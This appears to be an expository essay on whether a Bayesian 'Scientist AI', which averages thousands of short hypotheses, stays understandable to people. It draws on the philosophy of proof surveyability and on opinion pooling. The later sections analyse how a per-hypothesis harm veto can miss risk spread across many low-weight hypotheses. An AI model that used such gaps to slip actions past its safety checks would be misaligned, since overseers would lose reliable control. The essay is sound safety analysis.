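# Whether a Bayesian scientist AI stays understandable when it averages over thousands of short theories

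## How a Bayesian scientist AI weighs many theories at once

A Bayesian scientist AI is a proposed AI that would explain data and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. The main proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build the system. A user might ask whether a drug will work, or whether a planned action will hurt someone, and the system would return a probability.

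The system is called Bayesian because it would keep every theory that fits the data, give each one a weight, and answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Its designers expect each theory to be short enough for a person to read. It is harder to say whether a person could also understand the answers, which combine all the theories. That depends on how the weighting and averaging work.

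### Weights and averages

A *hypothesis* is one candidate theory, stated in language, mathematics or code, that gives probabilities to observations. For example, under hypothesis A, it rains in some town each day with probability one third, whatever happened the day before. Hypothesis B is the same except that the probability is one seventh. Both are tiny, but Bengio's 2024 post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* puts no limit on the size of a hypothesis. It suggests writing hypotheses as computer programs, since programs can represent any computable function. The set should then include the correct explanation, or at least the best one that a human could conceive. It will also include endlessly many bad ones, which the weights must separate from the good ones.

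Before any data come in, each hypothesis has a *prior*, a weight that depends on its length:

$$P(H) \propto 2^{-L(H)}$$

Here $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis in some chosen language, and $\propto$ means "proportional to", because the weights still need rescaling to add up to 1. Each additional bit halves the weight. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, and the idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work.

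The data enter through the *likelihood*, which is the probability a hypothesis gave to the observations that in fact came in. Suppose the town has a week with rain on Monday and six dry days after it. Hypothesis A gave that week a probability of $\frac{1}{3} \times (\frac{2}{3})^6$, about 0.029. Hypothesis B gave it $\frac{1}{7} \times (\frac{6}{7})^6$, about 0.057, so B fits nearly twice as well. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling gives the *posterior*, the weights of all the hypotheses after the data:

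$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{\sum_{H'} P(H')\,P(D \mid H')}$$

$D$ is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis in the set. If B takes one bit more to write down than A, its prior is half as large, which almost cancels its better fit. If A and B are the only hypotheses, A ends up with about 51 percent of the weight and B with 49.

The penalty grows quickly with larger differences in length. A hypothesis that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts with a prior $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times smaller, so it has to fit the data 1,024 times better to draw level. But the penalty applies only once, while a better fit helps the longer hypothesis with every observation. Over 100 independent observations, it catches up if it gives each of them about 7 percent more probability than its rival does. Over a million observations, an edge of less than a thousandth of a percent is enough. So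 the prior reliably favors the shorter of two hypotheses that fit equally well, but it does not keep hypotheses short when the world is complicated and there is plenty of data.

Once the weights are in place, the system can answer questions. The *mixture prediction* is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, each counted by its posterior weight (statisticians call it the posterior predictive):

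$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{H} P(H \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, H)$$

The AI computes the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ by multiplying the probability of $y$ under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's weight, then adding up the results. For rain tomorrow in the town, that is 0.51 times one third plus 0.49 times one seventh, or about 24 percent.

### The design

Bengio's earlier post *AI Scientists* splits this work between two neural networks. One generates theories, each with a frequency that approximates its posterior weight, and the other learns from the first how to answer questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops the split into a full research plan and names the two parts the *world model* and the *inference machine*. The world model takes in observations and produces weighted theories that explain them. The inference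 machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns that answer's probability.

Each theory in this design is a causal model, a graph whose nodes are statements about the world, such as "it rained last night" or "the grass is wet", and whose arrows run from causes to their effects. Each statement has a mechanism, a rule that gives its probability once its direct causes are fixed. The statements can be in ordinary or formal language.

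The two parts are separate because describing how the world works takes far less room than answering questions about it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, although strong play takes a large neural network and perfect play is beyond any computer. The equations of physics are similarly compact, but working out a molecule's properties from them can take enormous simulations. The hope is therefore that people can read the world model, which corresponds to the page of rules. The inference machine is a neural network that approximates the mixture prediction, because nobody can list all the hypotheses and add up their predictions.

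*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version. A network called the Predictor approximates the posterior probability of statements in natural language, and an Explainer proposes explanatory statements that the system can return with its answer. The prior still gives exponentially more weight to shorter causal models.

All of this is more a research program than a finished system. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), describes the work as under way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that the plan was to start with a rough early version, to which the mathematical guarantees would probably not yet apply.

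### Why the designers keep more than one theory

Most machine learning settles on a single explanation, at least implicitly. Maximum likelihood training searches for a network that fits the data as well as possible, and its objective gives no reason to find a second. Bengio objects that more than one theory can fit the data well. Even infinite data can be compatible with several causal models if the data come only from passive observation. Statisticians call the set of causal graphs compatible with the same observations a Markov equivalence class.

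Suppose surveys find that people who sleep badly also tend to have low mood. One model has poor sleep causing low mood, and another has low mood causing poor sleep. Both can match the surveys perfectly, because the joint probability of sleep and mood can be factored in either direction. But a sleeping pill that improves sleep should also lift mood under the first model and have no effect on it under the second. A system that had settled on the second model would be certain that the pill couldn't improve mood, and more surveys of the same kind would never correct it.

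Bengio warns that this failure leads to predictions that are "confidently wrong", and he worries about it most when the prediction concerns serious harm. Suppose two explanations of the data are equally good, but one gives a 90 percent chance that an action is harmful and the other gives 1 percent. A learner that keeps only one explanation may well report 1 percent. The mixture prediction is 45.5 percent, high enough to stop most people from going ahead. Bengio and colleagues point out that standard training objectives give the learner the same score whether it puts all its belief in one explanation or spreads it over both.

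The argument also applies to the meaning of instructions. A safety rule written in English has several plausible readings, and the hypotheses can differ over which one is right. If an action breaks the rule on some readings but not others, the average reflects that uncertainty. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when "harm" has several plausible interpretations, the system's probabilities move away from 0 and 1, and a guardrail that uses those probabilities will then probably reject the request.

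Averaging can still underestimate danger, however. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, so the one with the correct theory may be outvoted. To be sure of not underestimating the danger, the committee could follow its most alarmed member. Since real theories are not equally plausible, Bengio and colleagues also take the posterior into account, choosing the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. They prove that, with enough independent observations from a fixed source, this theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true theory's, provided the true theory is in the set with a prior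 above zero.

The distinction matters for understanding as well as for safety. When one alarming hypothesis triggers a veto, a person can ask to read that hypothesis, but an ordinary answer has no single hypothesis behind it. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues write, the system averages across both and has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them. The ambiguity remains until people supply new data.

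### Why the designers expect readable theories

A hypothesis is *readable* if a competent person can read it and say what it claims and predicts. One reason to expect readable hypotheses is that the prior favors short ones. A handful of statements takes far fewer bits than the numerical parameters of a neural network, so Bengio expects training to favor explanations made of statements. For example, a page of English with 3,000 characters takes about 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character. A network with a million parameters, very small by current standards, takes about 16 million bits at 16 bits per parameter. If the two fit the data equally well, the prior makes the page more probable by a factor millions of digits long.

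With enough data, a long theory can outweigh a much shorter one by fitting only slightly better, and in some fields the best known tool is a large model fitted directly to the observations. Bengio and colleagues allow that a theory could contain the parameters of a specialized machine-learning predictor, but they regard this as a last resort because such a theory would not be compact. They expect that a more abstract theory will usually do as well or better. Whether they are right depends on how compressible the world is, and the main evidence in their favor is the success of human science so far.

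A theory's length also depends on the language it is written in. A program can be very short and still be hard to follow, so a preference for short theories leads to readable ones only if the language is close to one that people use. The 2025 paper acknowledges that how to choose this language is an open question. The 2024 post offers a partial remedy, an extra training term that would encourage readability directly by favoring hypotheses that can be translated into natural language and back with little error.

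Another reason Bengio expects theories to look familiar is that a hypothesis can cite a published theory instead of spelling it out, much as a scientist cites a paper or an encyclopedia entry. Picking out one document among a hundred million takes only about 27 bits, whereas a wholly new theory has to be specified from scratch. New theories that build on existing concepts save some bits in the same way. Including human theories also helps with safety, because if the system considers every theory in the human literature, any good theory it misses is one that humans have missed too.

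Citing a paper does shorten a hypothesis, but the shorter length somewhat understates how hard the hypothesis is to understand. Those 27 bits cover only the reference, and the paper itself may run to 40 pages and require years of training to follow. A hypothesis made up of a dozen citations would be very short by the system's measure but could take a specialist a month to read.

The third argument concerns structure. Bengio and colleagues argue that the prior will favor world models made of many simple, specialized mechanisms, each involving as few variables as possible. For example, a person can check a rule connecting wet grass to rain and sprinklers without thinking about the rest of the model. *AI Scientists* similarly described the system's theories as coming in digestible pieces comparable to scientific papers. This is probably the strongest of the three arguments, because scientists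 cope in a similar way with a body of knowledge that none of them could hold in mind at once. Even on this argument, the number of pieces may be large.

Bengio also has a fallback in case theories can't be made fully readable. The 2024 post suggests that the concepts in a theory could at least be interpretable, even where the relations between them have no compact verbal form. Parts of chemistry already work this way. Exact quantum calculations are infeasible for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations, some of them purely numerical fits, whose variables still have names and definitions. A reader can see that such a fit relates, say, temperature and pressure to the speed of a reaction, but has to run it to learn what it predicts for a new mixture. By the definition above, a theory of this kind is only half readable.

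Suppose, however, that the designers are right on every point and each theory is fully readable. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the central component of the current design as an interactive, "queryable" network of theories, and a query goes to the whole network. The arguments from brevity, citation and structure all concern one theory at a time, but the answer is an average over all of them. The 2025 paper predicts that this average will generally remain uninterpretable when the inference machine gives it directly. Being able to read any theory in the collection therefore does not settle whether a person can also say why the average came out as it did.

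## What it means for a body of theory to be surveyable

A body of theory is *surveyable* if a competent person can grasp it well enough to say what it implies and why. This is a property of all the hypotheses together with their weights, unlike readability, which is a property of a single hypothesis. The word comes from the philosophy of mathematics, where people have argued for decades about proofs too long for anyone to follow. It has been used there in several senses, and a Bayesian scientist AI could easily be surveyable in the weakest sense without its users understanding any of its answers.

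### Copying a proof and understanding it

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the late 1930s that a mathematical proof must be surveyable. Mühlhölzer (2006), in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable*, takes this to mean that people can reproduce a proof with certainty, in the way they copy a picture. Floyd (2023), in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, lists what this involves: it must be possible to reproduce the proof, the copying must be easy and resemble the copying of a picture, and people must be able to tell for certain whether something is a copy. People can do all of this without knowing why the theorem is true.

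Even so, some proofs are not surveyable. Few people can tell a row of ten strokes from a row of eleven at a glance, and Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* has the same problem on a larger scale. Its proofs of fairly simple arithmetical results run to thousands of symbols. To work with them, a reader has to count the variables and do some arithmetic, although the book was meant to give arithmetic a foundation in logic. Mühlhölzer takes one of Wittgenstein's main arguments to be that people make such proofs surveyable only by bringing in concepts from outside the system. Something similar may happen with a posterior over ten thousand hypotheses. A person will probably sort the hypotheses into groups and label the groups, using concepts that may not appear in any of the hypotheses.

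In the narrow sense, though, a posterior is easy to survey. It is a list of hypotheses and weights in a computer file, which anyone can copy and check against the original. The same is true of a neural network's parameters, which nobody would call understandable. Floyd remarks that AI may produce results that people can't easily survey, and that they could respond either by explaining the results or by settling for reproducibility. Reproducibility isn't much help to someone deciding whether to take a drug.

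### The four-color theorem

According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colors and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly two thousand small arrangements of regions, called configurations, and showed that the map must contain at least one. The computer established that none of these configurations can occur in a smallest five-color map, so there is no such map. Lamberov (2024) reports in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* that this part took more than 1,200 hours of computer time.

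The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Proofs are traditionally convincing, surveyable, and formalizable (someone could write them out in formal logic). The four-color proof is convincing and formalizable, but it isn't surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem partly by experiment, because their confidence rests on empirical facts about how reliable computers are.

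He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician whose reputation is so great that other Martians accept whatever he says without proof. An AI that returned only a probability would put its users in much the same position as those Martians. Lamberov replies that people built computers and can explain how they work, which isn't true of Simon. That reply is weaker for a large neural network, whose builders often can't explain why it produced a particular output.

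Tymoczko's critics mostly defended the proof. Paul Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof when Teller can't follow it, and he saw no reason why that should change when nobody can. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that calculation has always had an empirical side, whether a person or a machine does it. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, but added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a human's.

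These replies seem largely right about whether to believe the theorem, but they leave open whether anyone understands why four colors are enough. Part of the trouble is that Tymoczko, as Secco and Pereira point out, sometimes used "survey" to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean verifying it step by step.

### Following the steps and grasping the whole

Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, distinguishes local from global surveyability. A proof is *locally surveyable* if a person can follow each step, and *globally surveyable* if a person can grasp the whole and see how the steps together establish the conclusion. Lamberov judges the four-color proof to be globally but not locally surveyable. Its plan fits in a paragraph and its main parts connect clearly, but no human can follow every step.

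If a posterior is made of short theories, a person could probably read any one of them and work out what it predicts. But reading 10,000 theories at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten months of full-time work, and the person might still be unable to say why the average came out at 30 percent and not 60.

Lamberov also discusses an intermediate kind of surveyability he calls "mesoscopic", in which a person grasps elementary steps in groups. This may be the most realistic kind to hope for with a large posterior. For example, a pharmacologist might treat all the theories in which a drug fails to reach the brain as a single unit and largely ignore their other differences.

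### Related ideas in machine learning and the philosophy of science

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, draws a distinction like Bassler's for machine learning models. A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is *simulatable* if a person can contemplate the entire model at once, which in practice means working through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. Lipton notes that a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise warns that nobody can work through a very large number of simple rules in their head.

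Lipton adds that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can differ greatly. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints is far too big to take in, but it reaches each answer after about 20 yes-or-no questions, which a person can follow. In a mixture, by contrast, every hypothesis contributes to every answer, so following a single prediction exactly means going through the entire collection.

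Bayesian averaging does much better on what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, meaning how well people can understand the learning procedure. Two short formulas give the rules for weighting and averaging, and mathematicians know a great deal about how they behave. But a person can know exactly how a system combines theories without knowing what those theories jointly imply.

Simulatability isn't quite the same as surveyability, either. With enough patience, someone could do every multiplication in a mixture by hand and still not see why the result was high. People can also understand a theory without calculating. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, the kinetic theory of gases describes a gas as moving molecules,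 so heating a sealed container makes them move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure. On de Regt and Dieks's account, intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills as well as on the theory, so the same theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another.

Their criterion is the closest of these ideas to what a user of a scientist AI needs. The user needs a sense of what would raise or lower a probability, but rarely has to reproduce it to the second decimal place.

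The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, set a much stricter standard. He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. By this standard a posterior with thousands of hypotheses is opaque to practically everyone, but so is most of modern science. Paulson (2023) observes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that doing mathematics today means trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work. A posterior could be opaque in Humphreys's sense and still be surveyable, because a person can leave much of it unread and still be able to say what the whole implies and why.

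### Proofs that machines have checked and nobody has read

Machine-checked proofs show how much checking a proof can differ from surveying it. In 2000 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier set out to verify part of the code behind the four-color theorem. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly specified what the code was supposed to do. The only solution was to formalize the entire proof. Mathematicians already understood the plan of the proof, and the machine check made them certain that it was correct.

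In a more recent case, nobody understands the plan. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

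One of those checkers finished checking the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so a person reading ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to finish it. McBurnett writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that no human has read it through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

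Someone who knows Lean can pick a line of this proof and see how it follows from the earlier lines, but people lack an overview of the whole proof. The posterior that Bengio and his colleagues expect is similar because it would also have a very large number of pieces that a person can check one at a time.

But length alone doesn't rule out an overview. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes two recent pieces of work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster did one with machine assistance and a Lean repository, and Buckmaster explained its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Tao could not then have vouched for every detail, but he knew how the work went, which he could not have learned from a checker's verdict. The other work is OpenAI's proof of September 2026 that solutions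 can blow up in finite time. It came with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and as far as Gamburd knew, nobody had read the text in full.

It isn't clear whether the Riemann proof has an overview of this kind. Landymore reports that Alpöge bets most of the proof is unnecessary, so a much shorter version may exist. But *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) notes that AI-generated proofs seem harder to compress than earlier very long proofs. It also cites results in logic showing that some true statements have no substantially shorter proof within a given system. A posterior might be similarly hard to compress, in which case any short account of it would leave out something that matters.

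A readable account can also fail to match what the machine checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that, for one lemma in OpenAI's proof, the Lean code establishes a weaker estimate than the one in the written text. Lean's check is still valid for the code, but it doesn't cover the version that people read. An AI could similarly return a probability with an explanation that doesn't match it.

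Some philosophers conclude that a proof like Alpöge's has little value. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want proofs to be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can believe a theorem for their own reasons rather than on someone's word. Enayat (2026), drawing on Yehuda Rav, argues in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, because a proof also carries methods and connections to other problems. This is a good reason to want a better proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but "empty" seems too harsh, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, and many theorems that had assumed it hold outright.

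Once Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands the proof. No comparable check exists for a scientist AI's prediction about a drug. A program could confirm that the AI had averaged its hypotheses correctly, but the prediction could still be badly wrong because all the hypotheses shared a false assumption. People who rely on such predictions therefore have more need to survey the hypotheses behind them than mathematicians have to survey a proof that Lean has accepted.

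### Four questions about a posterior

For a posterior, saying what the whole implies and why comes down to four questions:

1. Roughly what does it predict?
2. Which hypotheses carry the answer?
3. What evidence would change it?
4. Where is it likely to be wrong?

The rainy town from the previous section is an easy case. Its posterior gives about a 24 percent chance of rain tomorrow, with almost equal weight on hypotheses A and B. A wetter week would favor A, which predicts more rain. For example, three rainy days out of seven would raise A's weight from 51 to about 83 percent and the forecast to about 30 percent. The posterior is likely to be wrong if wet days tend to come in runs, because both hypotheses treat each day as independent of the day before.

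With thousands of hypotheses, researchers could test people's answers to the first three questions against the system. For the first, they could ask a person to guess various predictions before seeing them, and count how many guesses fall within, say, 10 percentage points. For the second, they could delete the hypotheses the person named and see whether the prediction changes. If a thousand similar hypotheses share the weight, the person should only need to name what they have in common. For the third, they could give the system invented data and see whether its probability shifts in the direction the person expected.

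A person may pass one part and fail another. Someone who has used the system for years might guess its probabilities well without being able to name a single hypothesis behind them, but would probably guess wrong when new evidence arrived. Surveyability also comes in degrees and varies by subject. A cardiologist might be able to survey what the system's theories imply about heart drugs but not what they imply about anything else.

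The fourth question is the hardest because a person can't answer it from the weights, which only compare the hypotheses with one another. In the rainy town, the 51 to 49 split doesn't show that A and B might both be wrong about wet days coming in runs. Anyone who knows a little about weather would notice the problem on reading either hypothesis. With ten thousand theories, a person would have to spot an assumption that all of them share, and that assumption may not be stated in any of them.

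## How an average of theories predicts what no single theory says

A person could read every hypothesis in a posterior and still be surprised by the system's answers, because averaging the hypotheses' predictions produces some features that no single prediction has. Two hypotheses are enough to show most of the arithmetic.

### Averages that fall between rivals

Suppose doctors studying a new virus give equal weight to two hypotheses about how long patients stay contagious. Under one, the period follows a bell curve centered on 10 days, and under the other, a bell curve centered on 30, both with a standard deviation of 2 days. The average is 20 days, but each hypothesis gives only a 0.6 percent chance that the period falls between 15 and 25 days. A hospital that isolated patients for 20 days would keep them twice as long as necessary if the 10-day hypothesis is true, and release them 10 days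 too early if the 30-day one is.

The mixture becomes misleading when it is reduced to one number. The full prediction is a curve with two humps, and anyone who sees it will notice the two rival theories. Adding an error margin to the single number doesn't show them. The variance of the mixture is the 4 within each theory plus the 100 between them, so its standard deviation is about 10 days. A reader who sees "20 days, give or take 10" will probably imagine a single hump around 20. That would put about 38 percent of the probability between 15 and 25 days, but the mixture puts only 0.6 percent there.

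For a yes-or-no question, the mixture prediction is a single probability, so there is no curve to look at. In *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine people's opinions, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) imagine three epidemiologists who are 20, 60 and 70 percent sure that polio will be gone by 2030. Their average is 50 percent, although none of them holds that opinion. Three epidemiologists who were all 50 percent sure would have the same average. Evidence that favored the most pessimistic member of the divided group would shift weight to that member and move the group's average toward 20 percent, while shifting weight within the unanimous group would change nothing. A user who sees only the average therefore can't tell what would change it.

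An average also always lies between the lowest and highest opinions, which can be a fault when the opinions come from people. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97 percent sure of a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96 percent sure of it. The average is 96.5 percent, yet the second opinion ought to make the doctor more confident, because it is a check on the first. This objection doesn't apply to a posterior, because rival hypotheses can't both be right and the system has already weighed them all against the same data. If one hypothesis gives 97 percent and another gives 96, the answer should lie in between.

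### Dependence that comes from ignorance

When all the hypotheses give an event the same probability, the mixture does too. But two events that are independent under every hypothesis are usually dependent under the mixture.

Suppose two patients with the same disease take a new drug. Let $A$ be the event that the first patient recovers and $B$ the event that the second does. Under hypothesis $H_1$ the drug works, and each patient has a 0.9 chance of recovery, whatever happens to the other. Under $H_2$ the drug is useless, and each has a 0.1 chance, again independently. The two hypotheses have equal weight, so the mixture gives each patient a 0.5 chance. For both patients together, it gives

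$$P(A \text{ and } B) = 0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.41$$

Two independent events with probability 0.5 would both happen only 25 percent of the time. Once the first patient has recovered, the second patient's chance is $0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82$. The chance rises because the recovery was nine times as likely under $H_1$ as under $H_2$, so the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, and $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If the first patient had not recovered, the second patient's chance would have fallen to 0.18.

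Neither hypothesis links the two patients. The dependence arises because the system is uncertain whether the drug works, and someone who already knew would learn nothing about the second patient from the first. Scientist AI's theories are causal graphs, so a user who wanted to know why the first recovery matters might look for an arrow connecting the patients and be confused to find none in any theory.

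Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, give a similar example in which two people agree that two events are independent. One gives both events a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. In the average, the events have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55, and the probability that both happen is 0.365, more than the 0.3575 that independence would require. Even this small gap means that a graph of the averaged opinion needs an arrow between the events, which neither person's graph has.

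For two hypotheses with weights $w$ and $1-w$ that both treat events $X$ and $Y$ as independent, the size of the gap is

$$P(X \text{ and } Y) - P(X)P(Y) = w(1-w)\,\big(P_1(X) - P_2(X)\big)\big(P_1(Y) - P_2(Y)\big)$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities under the two hypotheses. For the patients, this is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, the difference between 0.41 and 0.25. The gap disappears only if one hypothesis has all the weight, or if the two agree on the probability of $X$ or of $Y$. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to the philosophers Robert Laddaga, Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner. With more than two hypotheses the gaps can cancel out, but only by luck.

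The mixture can even reverse a relation on which all the hypotheses agree. Suppose the two patients compete for the nurses' time, so that one patient's recovery slightly lowers the other's chances. Under $H_1$, the second patient has an 88 percent chance of recovering if the first recovers and 95 percent if not. Under $H_2$, the chances are 5 and 11 percent. If the first patient's chances are still 90 percent under $H_1$ and 10 percent under $H_2$, the mixture gives the second patient about 80 percent if the first recovers and 19 percent if not. The first recovery therefore raises the second patient's chances sharply in the mixture, even though it lowers them under both hypotheses. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

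### Whether the lost independence matters

In 1977, Laddaga objected that averaging people's opinions can discard their agreement that two events are independent. He argued that scientists usually have theoretical reasons for treating events as independent, so a method that discards this agreement is badly flawed. Lehrer and Wagner replied in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (1983) that the loss is "nothing to get excited about", because much independence is accidental.

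Lehrer and Wagner use the example of a horse race in which someone gives horses a, b and c chances of 4/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and the rest of the field 2/9. Then "a or b wins" has a probability of 2/3, and "b or c wins" has 1/3. Both are true only if b wins, which has a probability of 2/9, or 2/3 times 1/3. The two statements are therefore independent, but only by coincidence, so it would not matter if averaging removed that independence. Lehrer and Wagner think the same is true of competing scientific hypotheses, though they concede in a note that independence can matter in cases such as repeated trials.

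For a scientist AI, Laddaga seems closer to the truth about what the independence means. When a causal graph has no arrow between two events, the missing arrow is a substantive claim about the world, not a numerical coincidence. But the mixture need not preserve that independence, because it learns by losing it. If the second patient's chance of recovery had stayed at 50 percent after the first recovered, the system would have learned nothing about the drug.

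A geometric average of the two hypotheses keeps the patients independent, but earlier recoveries then don't change the prediction for the next patient. This average multiplies the two hypotheses' probabilities for each possible outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the drug example, it gives a 25 percent chance to each of the four outcomes: both patients recover, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. If more patients took the drug, even a hundred recoveries in a row would leave the next patient's chance of recovery at 50 percent, while the ordinary mixture would put it at almost exactly 90 percent.

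The geometric average doesn't always preserve independence either. Pennock and Wellman show that it can fail when a third event depends on both of the independent ones. They also cite a 1987 theorem by Christian Genest and Carl Wagner about methods that, apart from rescaling, compute each outcome's combined probability only from the individuals' probabilities for that outcome. With five or more possible outcomes, no such method preserves every independence that all the individuals accept, unless it copies one individual's probabilities.

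Elkin and Pettigrew describe an alternative to averaging that keeps every opinion in a set, so the answer about a patient would be "either 90 percent or 10 percent". This preserves independence and meets all the other criteria on their list. It works well for two hypotheses, but with thousands, some hypothesis will give a probability near 0 and another near 1 on many questions. Without the weights, a user couldn't tell whether to take either seriously.

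Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless think Lehrer and Wagner were too relaxed, citing a result by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group whose pooled opinion loses independence in this way will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A Bayesian mixture should be safe from this as long as its users take all their odds from it, because its probabilities are consistent with one another. But users may take separate answers from the mixture and combine them by a rule that holds only within each theory. A user who learns that each of two patients has a 50 percent chance of recovery, and that the patients don't affect each other, may well multiply and get a 25 percent chance that both recover, when the mixture gives 41 percent. For ten patients, the same mistake gives a 0.1 percent chance that all recover, instead of 17 percent.

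Nuclear engineers face this problem when they estimate the risk of an accident. Two pumps of the same model may fail independently, but if engineers have underestimated the failure rate of one, they have underestimated it for both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and in its guidance tells analysts to include the effect or show that it is negligible. Deng (2018) notes in a conference presentation that when analysts leave this correlation out, putting average values into a risk model gives about the same result as the full calculation. When they include it, the averages can understate the chance that both pumps fail, just as 25 percent understates the chance that both patients recover.

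### Predictions from the tail

So far there have been only two hypotheses, which a person could easily read. Suppose instead that a posterior contains 1,610. The ten leading hypotheses have a weight of 2 percent each, and the other 1,600 have 0.05 percent each. Those 1,600 form the *tail*, the many hypotheses that each have very little weight but may together hold most of the total. Here the tail holds 80 percent, though real posteriors may be more concentrated.

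A user asks whether a planned action will cause serious harm. It certainly will under 140 of the hypotheses in the tail. Under all the others, including the ten leading ones, it certainly won't. The mixture prediction is

$$140 \times 0.0005 = 0.07$$

A 7 percent chance of serious harm is enough to stop many plans. But the action is safe under each of the ten leading hypotheses, so someone who read a summary of only those ten would see none of the hypotheses that produce the 7 percent.

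An automatic safety check could miss the danger too. Bengio's 2024 post proposes rejecting an action if, for any single hypothesis, the hypothesis's weight multiplied by the probability of harm under it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 1 percent, one leading hypothesis that predicted certain harm would trigger a veto, since its product is 2 percent. The 140 hypotheses would not trigger one, because each has a product of only 0.05 percent, although together they make harm three and a half times as probable as the leading hypothesis does. A much lower threshold would catch them, but it would also reject many actions that are dangerous only under one very improbable hypothesis.

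The rule in Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper uses only the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. Here it would select one of the 140 and return certain harm. If the ten leading hypotheses gave a 3 percent chance of harm instead of zero, each would have a product of 0.06 percent, slightly above the 0.05 percent for each of the 140. The rule would then return 3 percent, while the mixture prediction would rise to 7.6 percent. The paper's proof that the rule is cautious applies only after enough observations, and a posterior this spread out may not have reached that point.

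The NRC has a rule for much the same situation. Analysts may leave an accident sequence out of a risk estimate if it contributes less than 1 percent of the total for that type of hazard, but everything they leave out must add up to less than 5 percent. If the two limits conflict, the 5 percent limit takes precedence. Without it, analysts could split a serious accident into many small scenarios and drop them one by one. Each of the 140 hypotheses contributes about 0.7 percent of the total risk of harm, so under the 1 percent limit alone, an analyst could drop them all and report no risk. Under the 5 percent limit, the analyst could drop only six.

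### How many hypotheses there effectively are

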